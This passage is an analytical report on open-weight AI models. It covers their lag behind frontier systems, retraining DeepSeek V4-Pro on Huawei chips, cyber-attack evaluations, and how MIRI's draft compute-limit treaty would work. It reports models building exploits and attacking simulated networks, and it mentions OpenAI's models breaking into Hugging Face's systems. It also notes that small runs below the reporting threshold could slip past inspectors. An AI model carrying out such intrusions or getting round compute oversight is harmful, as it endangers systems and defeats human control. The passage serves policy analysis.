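Some improvements require no training. Anyone with the weights can connect the model to a search engine or to software that lets it write and run programs. Z.ai ran many of its tests of GLM-5.3 in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so better tools from one company can improve the results of another company's old weights. Users can also use more computation on each question, for example by taking the most common answer from 16 attempts, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero. AISI says its tests probably underestimate open models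 slightly, because it did not try to optimise their performance.

### Retraining V4-Pro on Huawei chips

In June 2026 a team in Shenzhen announced that it had retrained all 1.6 trillion parameters of V4-Pro on Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. The team included researchers from Huawei, the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute and other local institutions. It used a cluster of at least 1,000 chips, according to a Shenzhen government post cited in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026).

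Retraining a whole model takes much more memory than running it. The usual method stores about 16 bytes for each parameter: two for the weight, two for its gradient and twelve for the optimizer.

1.6 trillion × 16 bytes = 25.6 terabytes

That would fill the memory of 400 chips that hold 64 gigabytes each, before counting the intermediate results of the calculation. Running V4-Pro at 4 bits per parameter takes about 0.8 terabytes, or 13 such chips. The team reduced the load on the chips' memory by keeping the optimizer's data in the servers' ordinary memory and fetching it in pieces (Li, Luo and colleagues, *SLAI T-Rex*, 2026).

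With publicly available training software, the chips reached only 11.7% of their peak speed. The team raised this to 34.2%, close to what DeepSeek achieved with V3 on Nvidia chips, by rewriting many low-level routines and dividing the work differently. Shan and Patel report that DeepSeek released code on 30 September that lets six software packages, five of them its own, run on Huawei chips, so the next team may have less to do.

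The team wanted to improve V4-Pro at operations research, which includes turning practical problems such as delivery scheduling into equations that a computer can solve. Its average score on four tests rose from 70.2% to 77.3%. The biggest gain, from 43.9% to 61.9%, was in producing equations equivalent to the reference solution. The same approach raised the smaller V4-Flash from 60.5% to 71.8%, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini at 67.8%.

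The training used little compute. The project took a month and completed more than 1,500 training steps, with a final speed of 27 seconds per step, according to ifeng's *新突破！国产算力成功完成万亿级大模型全参数训练* (2026). At that speed, 1,500 steps take about 11 hours. If each chip peaks at roughly 800 trillion operations per second, 1,000 of them would do about 10²² operations in that time, around a thousandth of V4-Pro's pretraining compute. This estimate excludes trial runs and data preparation.

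Li, Luo and colleagues document their methods and scores in detail, but they ran the tests themselves. The number of chips is less certain because it comes from a local government with an interest in promoting the project. The early news coverage mentions 3,000 fine-tuning examples, while the paper, published in July, describes 10,000, so the 11 hours may not cover all the training behind the published scores.

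The Shenzhen project shows that people other than a model's developer can improve all of its weights without using Nvidia chips. The official announcement, carried by 新浪财经's *深圳国产芯片成功训练万亿级AI大模型* (2026), went too far in saying the run showed that Chinese chips could handle the training of top models. DeepSeek had already done the pretraining, apparently on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and the Shenzhen team left reinforcement learning for later.

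It also shows that cheap chip time isn't enough. The team had V4-Flash generate its own training examples. Increasing their number from 10,000 to 50,000 lowered its score on one test from 62.7% to 58.7%, probably because the model was learning from its own mistakes. Correcting the original 10,000 examples and adding short explanations of the reasoning raised the score to 64.2%. Operations research is well suited to this kind of correction because software can solve the equations and catch many of the errors.

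### How the floor rises without new pretraining

Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, which it had released in June 2026, and attributes every gain to post-training. Z.ai reports that scores rose from 46.2% to 66.9% in about two months on DeepSWE, a software engineering test, and from 4.6% to 28.3% on a difficult test of command-line work. GLM-5.3 ranked second and GLM-5.2 fifth on FrontierSWE, an independently run programming test, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*.

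GLM-5.2's weights were public, so in principle anyone with Z.ai's data, methods and chips could have made the same improvements, but few have those resources. Z.ai's model page does not list the compute used for post-training. The gains may also have depended on stronger models, since American security agencies accuse Z.ai, among other companies, of distillation. If GLM-5.3 learned from models released after GLM-5.2 was trained, part of its improvement came from continued progress at the frontier, which a halt would stop.

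Old weights also become cheaper to use. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming fell about five- to tenfold a year. It attributes the decline to competition, better hardware and better algorithms. People get much of this decline only by switching to newer models. If nobody released newer models, the computing power a dollar buys would still double about every two years at the rate Pilz and colleagues report. Anyone could also distil a large released model into a smaller one, using the large model's full output probabilities.

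Small models have improved quickly. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models that fit on a single gaming card costing under $2,500 matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch AI warns that developers of small models are more likely to optimise them for particular tests, so they may be further behind in real use. The finding also comes from a period when developers kept releasing new models, so it doesn't show how quickly people could shrink today's largest models to fit on a home computer if the releases stopped.

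A recent computer security result gives an idea of how much anyone can already do with open weights. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update. It succeeded for six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Anthropic had reported similar work by Claude Mythos Preview, but nobody controls who uses GLM-5.3 the way Anthropic controls who uses its model.

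Hardware improvements alone would cut the $1,000 to about $700 after one year and $500 after two. Better methods would reduce it further. Software makers can respond by getting fixes to users sooner, but they can't stop the price from falling.

### The chips needed to run a large model

The most capable open-weight models need more memory than most home users have. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). The table shows the fewest chips that could hold its weights. The RTX 5090 is a gaming card with 32 gigabytes of memory.

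| Bits per parameter | Size of K3's weights | H800 (80 GB) | Ascend 910C (64 GB) | RTX 5090 (32 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5,600 GB | 70 | 88 | 175 |
| 8 | 2,800 GB | 35 | 44 | 88 |
| 4 | 1,400 GB | 18 | 22 | 44 |

The model also needs room for its KV cache. Storing the weights with fewer bits saves memory but can make the model less accurate. At 4 bits per weight, three servers with eight H800s each would have about 500 gigabytes to spare. Renting them at the $2 an hour per GPU that DeepSeek assumed for V3 would cost $48 an hour, or about $420,000 a year. Forty-four gaming cards would cost up to $110,000, not counting the computers to put them in, but would exchange data slowly.

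A company, a university or a well-funded criminal group could therefore run K3, but few individuals could run it at home. Most people will rent the model from a hosting company, which a government can regulate. Serving millions of users requires far more chips than running one copy, so limits on chips would still restrict how widely people could use a released model. Those limits would be much less effective against a group that needs only one copy.

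### Ageing knowledge

A model's training data ends at a fixed date, so the model becomes less useful over time for work that depends on recent software, research or news. A search tool can supply current information, but the model may still make mistakes with ideas that are completely absent from its training data.

Further pretraining can add knowledge to the weights themselves. When the Shenzhen team trained V4-Flash on operations research documents before fine-tuning it, it scored 59.4% on producing equivalent equations, compared with 48.7% after fine-tuning alone. Training only on such documents lowered its scores on general tests by 10 to 15 points, so the team mixed in ordinary text. Updating a single subject this way takes fairly little text and computing power. Keeping a model up to date in every field would take much more, although still less than starting again.

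Many of a model's skills go out of date slowly, if at all. Mathematics doesn't change, and a model that can find flaws in old software stays dangerous for as long as people run that software.

### Whether developers keep releasing their best models

The starting point also depends on what developers choose to publish, and their policies can change. Meta's Llama models were once the leading open-weight models, but Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in July 2025 that the company would need to be careful about what it released. Alibaba has published the weights of many Qwen models, but it sold access to Qwen3-Max, its flagship in September 2025, without releasing them. A company that expects to earn money from a model has a reason to keep its weights private.

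Safety can also be a reason to delay releasing weights. On 14 August 2026 Z.ai announced that it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. In the meantime, it tested the model and gave selected security partners access. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, OpenAI and Anthropic instead permanently require organisations to register before using their most capable models for security work.

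Z.ai argued that defenders need open tools too. It said its models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, and it offered to scan open-source software for others. But it acknowledged that it could not control how people used or modified GLM-5.3 after release, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Two weeks is enough to fix some of the flaws the model has found, but not to get every hospital and small business to install the fixes.

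Governments have done little to influence these decisions so far. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models doesn't cover open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. China's president, Xi Jinping, has backed open weights while stressing human control over AI. If either government changed course, it could stop new releases from raising the starting point, but K3, V4-Pro and GLM-5.3 would remain available.

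### American companies already depend on Chinese weights

Chinese open models are already widely used across the American economy, according to a November 2026 report by the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). The chairs say that companies choose these models for their price, performance and flexibility, and that no American open model offers the same combination. They describe open release as a Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent, and say that Chinese companies have begun to profit from it.

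IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports what the companies told investigators. Airbnb uses a customised version of Alibaba's Qwen to help handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Another version summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash, a food delivery company, has deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. It estimates that replacing one of them, which is embedded in a larger system, could take six months. The third company in the investigation, Anysphere, makes the programming tool Cursor.

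Three companies are too few to show how common the practice is, and the chairs acknowledge that much of the use is hard to track. Airbnb and DoorDash have paid the Chinese developers nothing, so their use wouldn't appear in spending figures. But the investigators are unlikely to have picked the only large American companies that have found these models useful.

The chairs compare Chinese models to equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which American telephone companies installed because it was cheap. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports their warning that removing the models later would take years and cost taxpayers billions. The comparison is useful for companies that have built their products around a model. But a copy of Qwen on a private server looks like any other file, so it is harder for inspectors to find than a Huawei antenna on a tower. A ban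 would therefore mostly burden companies that obey the law and have harmless uses for the models.

### The benefits of openness

These companies use open weights for good reasons. A company can run an open model on its own servers, so customers' data never reaches the developer. The committees agree that running Chinese models on American servers greatly reduces the risk of sending data to China. A company can also adapt its copy to an unusual task, and it pays only for the computing power.

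The savings can be large. On security tasks that V4-Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 both always solved, AISI found that a task cost an average of $0.28 with V4-Pro and $12.50 with Opus at the developers' advertised prices. Low prices matter most to those with little money, including researchers and small companies in poorer countries.

Open weights also let outsiders examine a model. Some of AISI's safety research requires this access, and Will DePue could look for traces of Blackwell chips in Chinese models only because their developers had published the weights. Otherwise, the public would have had only the companies' own statements to rely on.

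The permanence of released weights makes release risky, but it also protects honest users. A hospital or laboratory that has tested a model can keep using the same version for years, whereas the developer of a closed model can change or withdraw it at any time. In 2026 the American government temporarily cut off foreign users from Anthropic's most advanced models, which it could not have done if those users had already downloaded them.

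Open weights have helped defenders even in security, where the risks are clearest. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, safeguards prevented leading American models from helping with the investigation, so Hugging Face used the open-weight model GLM-5.2. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argues that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks, told TechCrunch that this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Papadatos has the better argument about capabilities that mainly help attackers, because a developer can give defenders special access to a closed model but can't take an open one away from attackers.

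## How far behind the followers are

When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, it was about six weeks behind the best American models on a popular index of test scores. In May, American government testers had put DeepSeek's V4-Pro eight months behind. Both figures can be right, because they describe different models and come from different tests and different rules for deciding when a follower has caught up.

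### How to measure a lag

A follower's lag is the time since the public frontier first reached the follower's level of capability. To find it, researchers score many models on many tests, combine the scores into one number per model, and look up when a leading model first reached the follower's number.

Combining the scores is the difficult part, because tests differ in difficulty and few models have taken all of them. Researchers borrow a method from school exams, item response theory, which estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question at the same time. CAISI, the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, uses the simplest version:

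p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

Here p is the chance that a model solves a task, θ is the model's capability and δ is the task's difficulty. A model has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its capability, and a 73% chance of solving one that is one unit easier. Software finds the values of θ and δ that best fit the observed successes and failures.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the same theory, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. The index developed from Ho and colleagues' single scale, which they called an early attempt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on the index and GPT-5 scores 150. The frontier has gained about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, according to Epoch AI.

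Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6 in the figures Epoch AI published that May. OpenAI's GPT-5.1, released on 13 November 2025, scored 149.7, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November, scored 153.5. The public frontier therefore passed K2.6's level 153 days, or about five months, before K2.6 came out.

These scores are imprecise. K2.6's true score could plausibly be anywhere from 148 to 159. Epoch AI therefore counts an open model as having caught up unless the older closed model is significantly better. It randomly resamples the test results many times, recalculates both scores each time, and counts the open model as caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of the samples. By this rule, the best open models were four months behind on average between January and May 2026. Requiring the open model to have the higher score would have raised the average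 to six months.

The lag also grows between releases, because the follower's best model gets older. K2.6 was five months behind on the day it came out and more than six months behind by 28 May, when Epoch AI's analysis ended. The average lag is therefore longer when measured over every day than when measured only on release days.

### The published estimates

| Estimate | Published | Comparison | Lag |
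|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Best open and closed models since 2023 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Data to December 2025 | Best Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 months (range 4–14) |
| CAISI | May 2026 | V4-Pro in five fields | 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Best open and closed models in 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 on computer security | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Open and closed models on furniture assembly | 7 months |
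| Epoch AI | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 on computer security | 6–7 months |

The first two estimates cover nearly the same years and use the same index, yet one is more than twice the other. Part of the reason is that an American company, Meta, made some of the best open models of the period. On the index, Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model until OpenAI released its first reasoning models. Chinese developers started much further back and, according to Epoch AI, did not match GPT-4 until May 2024, 14 months after its release. Epoch AI also used different rules for what counted as a tie. Scores had to be within one point in the comparison of countries, while any difference that was not statistically significant counted as a tie in the comparison of open and closed models.

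The apparent rise in the lag from three months to four is weak evidence that open models are falling further behind. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the earlier figure, 1.1 to 5.3 months, includes the later one, and Epoch changed its averaging method between the two estimates.

The choice of follower matters even more. The next table applies the method from the K2.6 example to scores Epoch AI collected on 1 September 2026. Epoch AI also fitted a straight line through the record-setting models, and the last column gives the number of months since that line reached the follower's score.

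| Follower | Released | ECI | First frontier model above it | Months behind that model | Months behind the trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Pro (preview) | April 2026 | 149.2 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 8.5 | 9.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.0 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 5.0 | 7.6 |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 152.0 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 6.9 | 8.6 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | 4.4 | 5.1 |
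| V4-Pro (final) | August 2026 | 155.2 | GPT-5.3 Codex, February 2026 | 6.2 | 7.9 |

On Epoch AI's index, V4-Pro's preview is eight and a half months behind, almost the same as CAISI's figure of eight. The two organisations seem to disagree only because Epoch AI's headline figure tracks the best open model, which in April was K2.6 rather than V4-Pro.

V4-Pro and K2.6 came out four days apart and their scores differ by less than two points, but their lags differ by three and a half months. The frontier barely moved between August and November 2025 and then jumped, and it passed one model's score before this pause and the other's after it. The trend line avoids this problem, but it gives longer lags because it reaches most levels before an actual model does. For a single model, an estimate from either method could easily be wrong by two months.

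### Tests the developers have not seen

DeepSeek's own results put V4-Pro about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then roughly two months old. CAISI found that it performed more like GPT-5. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, so it didn't pick the ones that made V4-Pro look bad. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's published results to check that it was running the model properly. The scores below come from CAISI's evaluation.

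| Test | Availability of the tasks | GPT-5.5 | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| School competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME) | Public | 100% | 97% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | Public | 96% | 90% |
| Fixing software bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | Public | 81% | 74% |
| Security puzzles (CTF-Archive) | Public | 71% | 32% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | Restricted | 79% | 46% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | Private | 78% | 44% |

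The gap is three to seven points on the familiar public tests and more than thirty on the other three. One likely reason is that developers train for the tests that everyone reports. Epoch AI also finds that open models tend to do worse than closed models on private tests, which would make its four-month estimate too short. But the security puzzles are public too, so secrecy can't be the whole explanation. DeepSeek had not reported results on them, so it may have put less effort into that skill. Models also score close to the maximum on the mathematics and science tests, which leaves little room for a better model to score higher.

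Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2's programming ability was between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, both released within the previous two months. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found its overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which is six months older. GLM-5.2 scored 42% on PortBench, compared with 61% for Opus 4.8, but did slightly better than Opus on the mathematics tests.

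CAISI's overall score combines these results on a scale where a model with 400 more points has ten times the odds of solving a task. V4-Pro has 800 points and GPT-5.5 has 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds are 14 times as high. On a task that V4-Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed 93% of the time. This gap is an average across different skills, and it is far smaller in mathematics and larger in some kinds of programming.

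CAISI's method gives its five fields equal weight, but a company that wants help with programming could reasonably weight them differently and get a different lag. The formula also treats every task as equally informative, although some tasks separate strong models from weak ones much better than others. Outsiders can't check PortBench because CAISI keeps it private, and CAISI is part of a government that is competing with China. But the close agreement with Epoch AI's index makes it unlikely that these problems distorted the eight-month estimate much.

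CAISI also gave each model the same number of tokens, regardless of the price per token. That is fair for comparing capability, but it understates what a follower's model can do on a given budget. In AISI's tests, a long simulated cyberattack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19 with V4-Pro, so the price of one attempt with Opus would cover about seventy with V4-Pro. Extra attempts help only if the model sometimes succeeds and the user can recognise a success.

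The six-week estimate for Kimi K3 comes from *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous writer on AI. It uses the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which gives 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short programming problems. On the ECI, the post puts K3 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. scaling01 prefers the ECI because it depends less on weights that somebody chose, but considers the Artificial Analysis index a better guide to everyday usefulness.

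K3 also did well on Moonshot's own list of 35 tests, beating Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and Anthropic's stronger Fable 5 on 12. But 24 of the tests were about images or agent tasks, and none covered computer security. In early results on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older.

### Computer security

Governments have studied the lag most closely in computer security, because it determines how long defenders have before anyone can use today's best attack capabilities without safeguards. AISI gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. In AISI's tests of longer attacks on simulated networks, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. AISI therefore puts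 the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for open models released between January and September 2025.

V4-Pro did worse. It was five months behind on the short tasks, but in the main simulated attack it did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the frontier of security capabilities even at release. AISI considers the simulated attacks weaker evidence because it has few of them. They also don't show whether a model stalls because it lacks a security skill or because it loses track of a long task.

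AISI warned that its results might not carry over to the large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. The first evidence on this came from the British and American institutes' joint test of Kimi K3, reported in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In *The Last Ones*, a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps. The most capable American models averaged 28.5, and GLM-5.2 averaged 11.

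K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the best closed models. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone gave it initial access. The simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a well-protected company would be much harder to attack successfully.

The difference was greater in a test of turning 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, while the leading American models averaged 76%, as The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports. The American models achieved arbitrary code execution in an average of 20 of the 41 cases, and K3 never did. The institutes call these results preliminary. They estimated K3's overall security capability from this one test,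 and they switched off the American models' external safeguards, so ordinary customers could not have got the same results.

Dario Amodei said in May that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous security capabilities, and the security tests are consistent with his claim. So is Epoch AI's October estimate that GLM-5.3, the best open model on its security index, was six to seven months behind. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) contrasted Amodei's claim with K3's release ten weeks after he made it, as a sign of how quickly an American lead can shrink, but K3 rivalled the leaders on general tests.

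The Decoder suggests that distillation explains why K3 is much stronger in general than in security. Anthropic's filters block requests for advanced attacks, so a dataset of Claude's answers would contain few examples of them. This is plausible, but American agencies also accuse Z.ai of distillation, and CAISI found its GLM-5.2 closer to the frontier in security (about four months behind) than in general (about six). Moonshot may instead have trained K3 less on security.

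### Whether the gap is closing

Cloutier and colleagues argue that a single trend line is the wrong way to describe the gap because the gap moves in cycles. A leading company finds a new way to make models more useful and jumps ahead, then the others work out what it did and catch up. The researchers divide the history of language models into periods of early scaling, reasoning and agents, and measure the gap in each period with the tests that mattered at the time.

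The researchers put Llama 2 70B almost 36 points behind GPT-3.5 Turbo at the start of the first period, on a scale where the period's best model scores 100. Open models took 8.5 months to match o1, which began the reasoning period, and 4.8 months to pass Claude Opus 4.5, which began the agent period in November 2025. They conclude that the catch-up time halves with each period.

That rule rests on three periods, and the length of the third depends on which model is chosen as the one to beat. GPT-5.2 came out within weeks of Opus 4.5 and scored higher on the researchers' own tests. Open models took six months to pass it, so with GPT-5.2 as the model to beat, the third period would be less than a third shorter than the previous one. The researchers also acknowledge that high scores don't prove a model is better in use. Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 on their combined score, but they still prefer Fable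 for their daily work.

Cycles would explain why short-term measurements disagree about whether the gap is growing or shrinking, because the result depends on whether the measurement comes just after a leader's breakthrough or just after a strong open release. AISI saw the security gap narrow up to June 2026, but it was comparing GLM-5.2 with models from before the jumps of April. That same April, Epoch AI reported that Tang Jie, the chief executive of Zhipu, had said the gap between American and Chinese AI might be widening.

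All these lags measure how long ago the frontier was at the follower's current level. If the frontier speeds up, the follower will need longer than that to reach today's frontier. scaling01 extended the trend in Chinese models' scores and estimated that they would match Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months (range roughly 9 to 14) after Anthropic announced it in April 2026. The lag measured backwards was about five months. The forecast may be slightly too pessimistic about the followers, because it used a preliminary score for K3 that was almost two points lower than the one Epoch AI later published.

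### Models the leaders have not released

Measuring the lag against public models leaves out models that the leaders haven't released. Anthropic's employees had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, but the company didn't release Fable 5, which scores about the same, until 9 June. For those three and a half months, the best public model was less capable than what Anthropic had internally. Epoch AI lists this as another reason why its estimates of the lag may be too short.

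Delays between training and release are not new. Cloutier and colleagues point out that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release, so unreleased models don't necessarily make recent lags more misleading than old ones. Followers also finish their models before releasing them, so only the difference between the two delays should count. American companies probably have the longer delay because they do more safety testing, and scaling01 guesses that this could add about a month to the lag.

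### From months to compute

A lag in months can be converted into a gap in effective compute, which makes it possible to check whether the measured lags fit the followers' shortage of chips. If the frontier's effective compute grows by a factor of G each year, a follower that is L months behind has the effective compute that the frontier had L months ago. The gap between them is

G^(L/12)

If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, as in the earlier examples (fourfold from physical compute, threefold from efficiency), the leader has 12^(4/12) = 2.3 times as much of it as a follower four months behind, and 12^(8/12) = 5.2 times as much as one eight months behind. If the follower has a tenth of the leader's physical compute, it must get 10 / 2.3 = 4.4 times as much out of each operation in the first case, and 10 / 5.2 = 1.9 times as much in the second. The measured lags therefore imply that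 followers use compute roughly two to four times as efficiently as the leaders.

Both growth rates are uncertain, so the table shows several combinations. The threefold and fourfold figures for compute are Epoch AI's estimates of spending. That spending also pays for serving customers, and each dollar buys more computing power every year.

| Compute growth × efficiency growth | Yearly growth (G) | Advantage needed at a 4-month lag | Advantage needed at an 8-month lag |
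|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 1.5 | 6 | 5.5 | 3.0 |
| 3 × 3 | 9 | 4.8 | 2.3 |
| 4 × 3 | 12 | 4.4 | 1.9 |
| 5 × 3 | 15 | 4.1 | 1.6 |
| 4 × 10 | 40 | 2.9 | 0.9 |

If efficiency improves tenfold a year, a tenfold shortage of compute should produce a lag of about eight months, so the followers could be that far behind without any special advantage. To be only four months behind, they would still need one in every row of the table.

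V4-Pro allows a more direct check that doesn't assume a tenfold gap. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that GPT-5's training took 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Eight and a half months after GPT-5, V4-Pro's preview scored within a point of it, after pretraining that took 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a seventh as much. If efficiency across the field triples each year, the compute needed would have fallen by a factor of 2.2 in that time. That leaves a factor of about 3 for DeepSeek's own advantage, in the middle of the range above. If efficiency instead improves tenfold each year, DeepSeek's own advantage is only a factor of 1.3.

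Another pair of models suggests a smaller advantage. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b took 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and scored 140.7 on the ECI in August 2025. DeepSeek's updated R1 had scored 142.0 about ten weeks earlier with 4.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The two companies look similarly efficient here, with DeepSeek slightly ahead, although OpenAI may not have put its best methods into a model that anyone can download.

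If Epoch AI's guess of a several-fold saving from distillation is right, that alone could account for an advantage of two to four times, without any better engineering.

Part of the followers' efficiency advantage may also be a measurement error. If the leaders' real capabilities are 3.5 months ahead of what they have released, as Anthropic's were in early 2026, lags of 4 to 8 months become 7.5 to 11.5 months. With twelvefold growth, the followers would then need to be at most about twice as efficient as the leaders, and at the longest lag no more efficient.

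## What would still work under a halt

Followers have stayed four to eight months behind leaders who kept releasing better models for them to learn from. A halt would end the supply of better models, but followers would keep everything they already had. Their further progress would depend first on which countries stopped.

### One country or all of them

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, they estimate that the next closest developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. The authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants a global halt because it expects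 superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at every mental task, to cause human extinction.

The forecast that Chinese models would need 11 months to match Mythos Preview is a better guide to how long catching up would take than the measured lags, which fit six months but only describe the past. Even that forecast assumed the usual pace of improvement. Without newer American models to learn from, the last part of catching up could take longer.

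After a one-sided halt, the developer that reaches the old frontier can keep adding chips and go beyond it. Others can then copy its methods and train on its outputs, so every way of catching up still works, but with a different developer in the lead. A halt that all the major powers join and enforce would change much more.

### Distillation and copying up to a ceiling

In a joint halt, distillation would still work up to the level at which the leaders stopped. MIRI's draft agreement lets companies keep running existing models, so followers could go on buying or harvesting their answers. If governments shut down the strongest models, people would still have the answers they had saved, and no treaty could reliably ensure that every copy was found. But a student model rarely outperforms its teacher except on tasks where software can check the answers, and the halt would keep better teacher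 models from being built.

Copying would also keep narrowing the gap after a halt, but only until many developers had roughly what the leaders had when they stopped. Published methods would remain available, and the leaders' secret methods could still spread through their staff, some of whom would lose their jobs in a halt. *The Closing Window* warns that researchers could move to countries that are hard to monitor.

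Open-weight models released before a halt would remain available, setting a minimum level of capability. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and concede that nobody could stop people from using the ones with open weights. They propose limiting further training instead.

### The limits in MIRI's draft

The draft prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a third of what V3's pretraining took. Developers must report any run above 10²² FLOP in advance, hand over the code and data for inspection, and use only approved methods. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both agree in writing before the run starts. Smaller runs need no permission. The coalition's technical body can make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. Inspectors count low-precision operations like V3's in full.

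Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s must be in a declared, monitored facility. At 35% of peak speed, which V3's training reached, 16 H100s would take three weeks to do a run of 10²² FLOP and almost six years to do one of 10²⁴. A group could therefore hide a small run on a permitted cluster, but would need to hide many more chips for a large one.

### Whether old compute counts

Any such limit needs a rule for models that already exceed it. V4-Pro's pretraining took 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If that compute counted towards the limit, a hospital that fine-tuned V4-Pro for an hour would break the law. If it didn't count, a developer could legally train V4-Pro for another 10²⁴ FLOP and get a better model than anyone could legally train from scratch.

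Scher and colleagues choose a middle course. They treat all further training of a model from before the agreement as post-training, ignore the compute already in it, and limit the new training to 10²³ FLOP. Several of the cheap improvements described in earlier sections would fit:

| Further training | New compute (FLOP) | Under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Distilling R1 into a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model | 2.5 × 10²¹ | No permission needed |
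| Retraining V4-Pro for operations research | About 10²² | On the border of needing permission |
| DeepSeek's R1, starting from V3 | At most 5 × 10²² | Permission needed |

The R1 figure assumes that its 41,000 GPU-hours ran as fast as V3's pretraining. Reinforcement learning is usually slower, so the figure is probably too high. The draft could therefore allow someone to turn a base model into a good reasoning model, if the inspectors agreed, but it would prevent much larger reinforcement learning runs.

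The draft applies the limit to each run, and its definitions leave unclear whether successive runs on the same weights count together. Inspectors could refuse a suspicious series of larger runs. But nobody would have to report runs below 10²² FLOP, so a patient group could keep improving a downloaded model in small steps. It's unknown how much the model would improve. Z.ai made large improvements to GLM-5.2 through post-training alone, but hasn't disclosed how much compute this took.

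### How much compute new methods need

Limits on training don't stop people from finding better methods. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines how much a limit on compute would slow that work. Barnett, who also helped write the MIRI draft, listed 36 pretraining innovations that Meta used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek used in V3. For each one, he added up the compute used to train all the models in the original paper and noted how powerful the chips were.

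| Innovation | Year | Compute for the experiments (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ |
| Rotary position embedding, a way to encode word order | 2021 | 9.6 × 10¹⁹ |
| FlashAttention, a faster way to calculate attention | 2022 | 6.2 × 10²⁰ |
| Growing training text as fast as model size | 2022 | 1.1 × 10²³ |
| DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design | 2024 | 1.2 × 10²³ |
| DeepSeek's compressed attention | 2024 | 1.6 × 10²³ |
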